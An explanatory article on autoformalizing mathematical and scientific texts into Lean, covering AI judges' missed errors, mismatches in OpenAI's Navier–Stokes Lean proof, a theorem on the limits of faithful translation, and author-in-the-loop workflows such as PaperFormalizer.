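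These results don't establish how often the newest models are wrong, because nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. In a test on older translations, the two reviewing models missed about one in six of the errors that humans had found. Opus 5.5 also reviewed some of its own work, and the textbooks may have been in its training data.

AI judges have also failed badly on a larger project. In spring 2026, Meta announced that its agents had formalized 26 mathematics textbooks, with other AI agents doing most of the checking for faithfulness. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users' responses. The project counted 56% of the target statements in one book as formalized, but Jack McCarthy, who went through them, couldn't find a single accurate one. That is one reader's verdict on one book, and the models are now several months old. But if judges could pass a whole book of bad statements,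 an average error rate from a small test is a poor guide to a particular project.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

Even if the statement of a theorem is faithful, its formal proof may not follow the written one. In September 2026 OpenAI published a written proof and a Lean proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The theorem stands as proved, because Lean checked the formal proof, but Bastounis and colleagues found two places where the Lean proof doesn't follow the written one.

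One is a lemma that bounds the derivatives of a function N⁻¹F by those of a function F:

```
paper:  m derivatives of N⁻¹F  ≤  constant × (m + 4 derivatives of F)
Lean:   m derivatives of N⁻¹F  ≤  constant × (m + 5 derivatives of F)
```

The Lean version is weaker than the paper's because it requires control of one more derivative of F. The paper's version may well be right too, since its argument sums terms that shrink like 1/|k|³ over a two-dimensional grid, and such a sum is finite for any power above 2. The Lean proof uses the fourth power, which requires the extra derivative.

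The other mismatch is in a bound on a term involving the fluid's pressure. The Lean bound contains a quantity that the paper's bound doesn't. The agents reached the Lean bound by a different argument, which avoids a theorem the paper cites.

Bastounis and colleagues claim that the Lean code is no evidence that the written proof is right, though they don't claim that the proof is wrong. An agent asked to produce a Lean proof may use the written one as a guide, but it succeeds with any proof that Lean accepts. In a small demonstration, they gave ChatGPT a wrong proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the true value is 1. Asked to write this argument in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result.

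A reader who only wants to know whether the equations can blow up can ignore the mismatches, but a mathematician who reuses the paper's lemma elsewhere is relying on a version that Lean never checked. People who assemble models from scientific papers are mostly in the mathematician's position, because they reuse the intermediate claims.

GPT-6 Astra described each mismatch in about three minutes after the researchers told it which passage to examine. Confirming its findings took a lot of careful manual work. This suggests that language models are already useful for auditing translations, as long as somebody checks their findings.

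### A theorem about ambiguity

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a limit on what any automatic translator can do. Their proof uses a hierarchy of problems that no program can solve, the simplest of which is the halting problem.

| Level | Question about a computer program | What it takes to answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Does it stop within 1,000 steps? | Run it and see |
| 1 | Does it ever stop? (the halting problem) | Answer "no" until it stops, then change to "yes" |
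| 2 | Is there an input on which it never stops? | The same method, with a device that answers level-1 questions |
| 3 and up | Questions with further layers of "there is" and "for every" | The same method, with a device for the level below |

At level 1, the answer changes at most once and is eventually right, but while it remains "no", nobody knows whether it will change. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program answers the halting question correctly in every case. Level-2 problems are strictly harder, because they would remain unsolvable even with a hypothetical device that answered every level-1 question. Bastounis and colleagues number the levels by the Solvability Complexity Index, which counts how many nested limits of this kind a problem requires.

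To connect this with translation, they imagine a textbook that chooses a polynomial p and defines n as the smallest natural number for which

```
p(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0
```

has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, x_k. It then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

The algebra is trivial, but r exists only if n does. If p is x₁ + x₂ + n − 3, there are solutions for n up to 3 but none for n = 4, so the smallest n without a solution is 4, and r = 1/5. If p is x₁ + x₂ − n, then x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 is always a solution, so the book has defined neither n nor r. Lean may not report an error, because Mathlib's operation for the smallest number in a set returns 0 when the set is empty. A translator who uses it gets n = 0 and r = 1, and Lean verifies that 2² = 1 + 2 + 1.

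The theorem concerns a computable list of *all* polynomials with integer coefficients in k + 1 variables, where k is at least 9. No program can determine, for every polynomial on the list, whether n exists, even if the program can use a device that solves the halting problem. The number 9 comes from work on Hilbert's tenth problem, which showed that "this program stops on input n" can always be rewritten as "this equation has a solution", using nine unknowns. "There is an n for which the equation has no solution" can therefore express "there is an input on which the program never stops", the level-2 question in the table. Bastounis and colleagues reach every higher level by adding layers of "there is" and "for every" to the definition of n.

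They then consider a translator that always returns either a faithful translation or a correct verdict that the text has none. Such a translator would have to settle whether n exists at every level, so no finite level is enough. They summarise this by calling faithful autoformalization "harder than any computational problem".

### How much the theorem rules out

The mathematics is convincing, but the summary is too strong for most purposes. The theorem applies to a translator that must be right about every text on an infinite list and may never answer "I don't know". Bastounis and colleagues conclude that a trustworthy translator would have to give that answer in many cases, and the theorem doesn't rule out a translator that does. It also doesn't show that hard cases are common. The halting problem is unsolvable in general, yet programmers routinely prove that particular programs stop, and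 Lean normally requires such a proof before it accepts a recursive function. A textbook author who defines n this way would usually prove that n exists, and a translator could require that proof.

The theorem also depends on the view that a sentence about a nonexistent n has no faithful translation. Bertrand Russell argued in 1905 that "the present king of France is bald" claims, among other things, that there is such a king, so the sentence is false. On this reading, the textbook's remark becomes "there is a smallest such n, and if r = 1/(n + 1), then the identity holds". A program can write that for every polynomial on the list without working out whether n exists. Proving the result may be impossible, but that is a separate task from translating it. Bastounis and colleagues could reply that mathematicians treat a definition that picks out nothing as a mistake, not a false claim. Even so,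 the translator could mark the existence of n as something the author still has to prove.

Most ambiguity in scientific prose comes from choices missing from the text. No amount of computing power would recover what "people they meet" leaves unspecified, whereas every word in the polynomial example has one exact meaning and the difficulty is purely mathematical. Mathematical notation can also leave a choice unspecified. *Natural-Language Mathematical Statements to Formal Statements* (Ma, 2026) lists six formal objects that a single integral sign might stand for. With so few options, a translator that can't tell which one the writer meant can ask.

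Asking the author whether n exists wouldn't make the level-2 problem solvable, because the author may not know either. But the author can say "assume that it does", which is enough to write a faithful statement. The theorem is about a translator that receives only a text, so it doesn't apply to one that can ask questions.

### Asking the author

*PaperFormalizer* (October 2026) describes a system built around such questions. Its agents work through a mathematical paper in stages:

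1. An agent splits the paper into definitions, assumptions and results, and records which depend on which.
2. A reviewing agent checks whether each item matches the paper, has exactly one sensible reading, and is correct.
3. If the context settles an unclear passage, the agent writes the chosen reading into the paper's record, where the author can change it. If the context doesn't settle it, the agent stops and asks.
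4. If a result is wrong, another agent proposes a repair. If the repair would alter the substance of a main result, the author decides whether to adopt it, reject it or request another.
5. Agents write the approved statements in Lean and prove them, and the system links each hypothesis to the assumption in the paper that it came from.

The questions are in ordinary mathematical language, so the author doesn't need to know Lean.

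The developers tested it on one of their own papers, about estimating a treatment's effect during extreme events. Five of the paper's seven results didn't hold as printed. The main formula requires that who gets the treatment be unrelated to people's possible outcomes even after taking the extreme event into account, and the paper's assumptions didn't guarantee that. The reviewing agent constructed a case in which the treated half of the population would respond strongly during an extreme event and the untreated half would barely respond. The formula uses only the treated half, so it gives an effect of 1.5 when the true average is 0.75. The developers accepted repairs, and the agents then proved all seven revised results in Lean.

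The agents also made 94 readings explicit and raised four more points that only the authors could settle. One was whether a certain constant may depend on the sample size, which an automatic translator would have had to guess.

The system was equally careful with two other papers by the same team. It proved all 12 results in one of them as printed. In the other, it proved 20 of 29 and refuted two that could not be repaired, neither of them a main result. These results are promising, but the developers ran the system on their own work, and three papers are too few to establish a success rate. The bigger weakness is that an agent can ask only about ambiguities it notices. If it reads "people they meet" as the fixed-contacts form without considering another reading, it won't ask the author. Listing the chosen readings is a partial remedy, but only if the author reads all 94.

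Other workflows require a person to approve some or all of the formal statements. *Formalizing inverse problems in the age of AI* (2026) describes a project on textbook material in which a person signs off on each formal statement and the project records the approval. Agents in that project formalized one definition awkwardly, and nobody noticed until much of the code depended on it. The repair took several hours of agents' time. In Armstrong's workflow, the author approves the key statements before the agents freeze them. Each hypothesis must come from the text, set up the types that Lean needs, or be a correction approved by the author.

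In *Paper2Lean* (2026), one agent writes each statement, a second compares it with the source, and a third repairs it until the second accepts it. This is faster, but any errors the second agent misses can remain in the final statement. The instructions printed in *Beyond the Library* (2026) require formalizations that are "100% faithful to the paper", tell the agent to work for 23 hours, and add "Do not ask questions until then." If the paper is ambiguous, the agent has to guess the intended meaning and can meet the faithfulness requirement only if it guesses correctly.

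### When the source is a whole literature

A model of an epidemic or a cell might draw on a thousand papers, and many of their authors will have died, changed jobs or forgotten the details. Others won't answer, as Tiwari and colleagues found when they wrote to biological modellers.

Authors who do reply can be wrong about their own work. The developers of PaperFormalizer hadn't noticed the errors in five of their seven results. With experimental papers, an author may explain what they believe now, but the data support only what the experiment tested. Laboratory records or the original code are then better evidence of what the paper's claim covers.

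Other questions can't be settled by asking an author, because they arise only when papers are combined. Suppose one paper counts people as "recovered" when they stop being infectious and another when their symptoms end. Each group can explain its own definition, but neither intended a meaning for the two combined. Whoever builds the combined model has to decide how the definitions relate, and should record that decision in the model as a new scientific judgement, under their own name, rather than as something found in the literature.

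Expert reviewers can make these decisions, but they can't check everything. At 94 readings per paper, a thousand papers would have 94,000 readings, and a reviewer who spent one minute on each would need about 1,570 hours, or nine months of full-time work. Colleagues would need to check the same readings, because the biologists who made index cards for MITRE often recorded different findings from the same paper. Checking a random sample is much faster. If 300 random readings were all correct, the reviewer could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all readings were wrong. That could still leave almost 940 mistakes, any of which might be in the part of the model that matters.

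Experts' time is better spent on readings that change an answer. For example, software could run the model under each alternative reading and show reviewers only the choices that affect next week's predicted hospital admissions. This comparison covers only readings that a translator has proposed, so a random sample would still be useful for finding others. ARIA is already funding tools that show reviewers hidden assumptions and edge cases.

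A shared library could also fill part of the author's role. Min, He and colleagues (2026) argue that in fields without a formal library, the main work of formalization is building the missing definitions and background theory. If epidemiologists first agreed on formal definitions of "recovered" and "contact", with several variants of each, a translator would only have to determine which variant a paper uses. Reviewers could check that much faster than a page of equations, and any author who is still reachable could be asked the same question.

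Translators may force unusual ideas into the available definitions, as language models did with quantum states. A library for science therefore needs a "none of these" option, and people to write a new definition when a translator chooses it.
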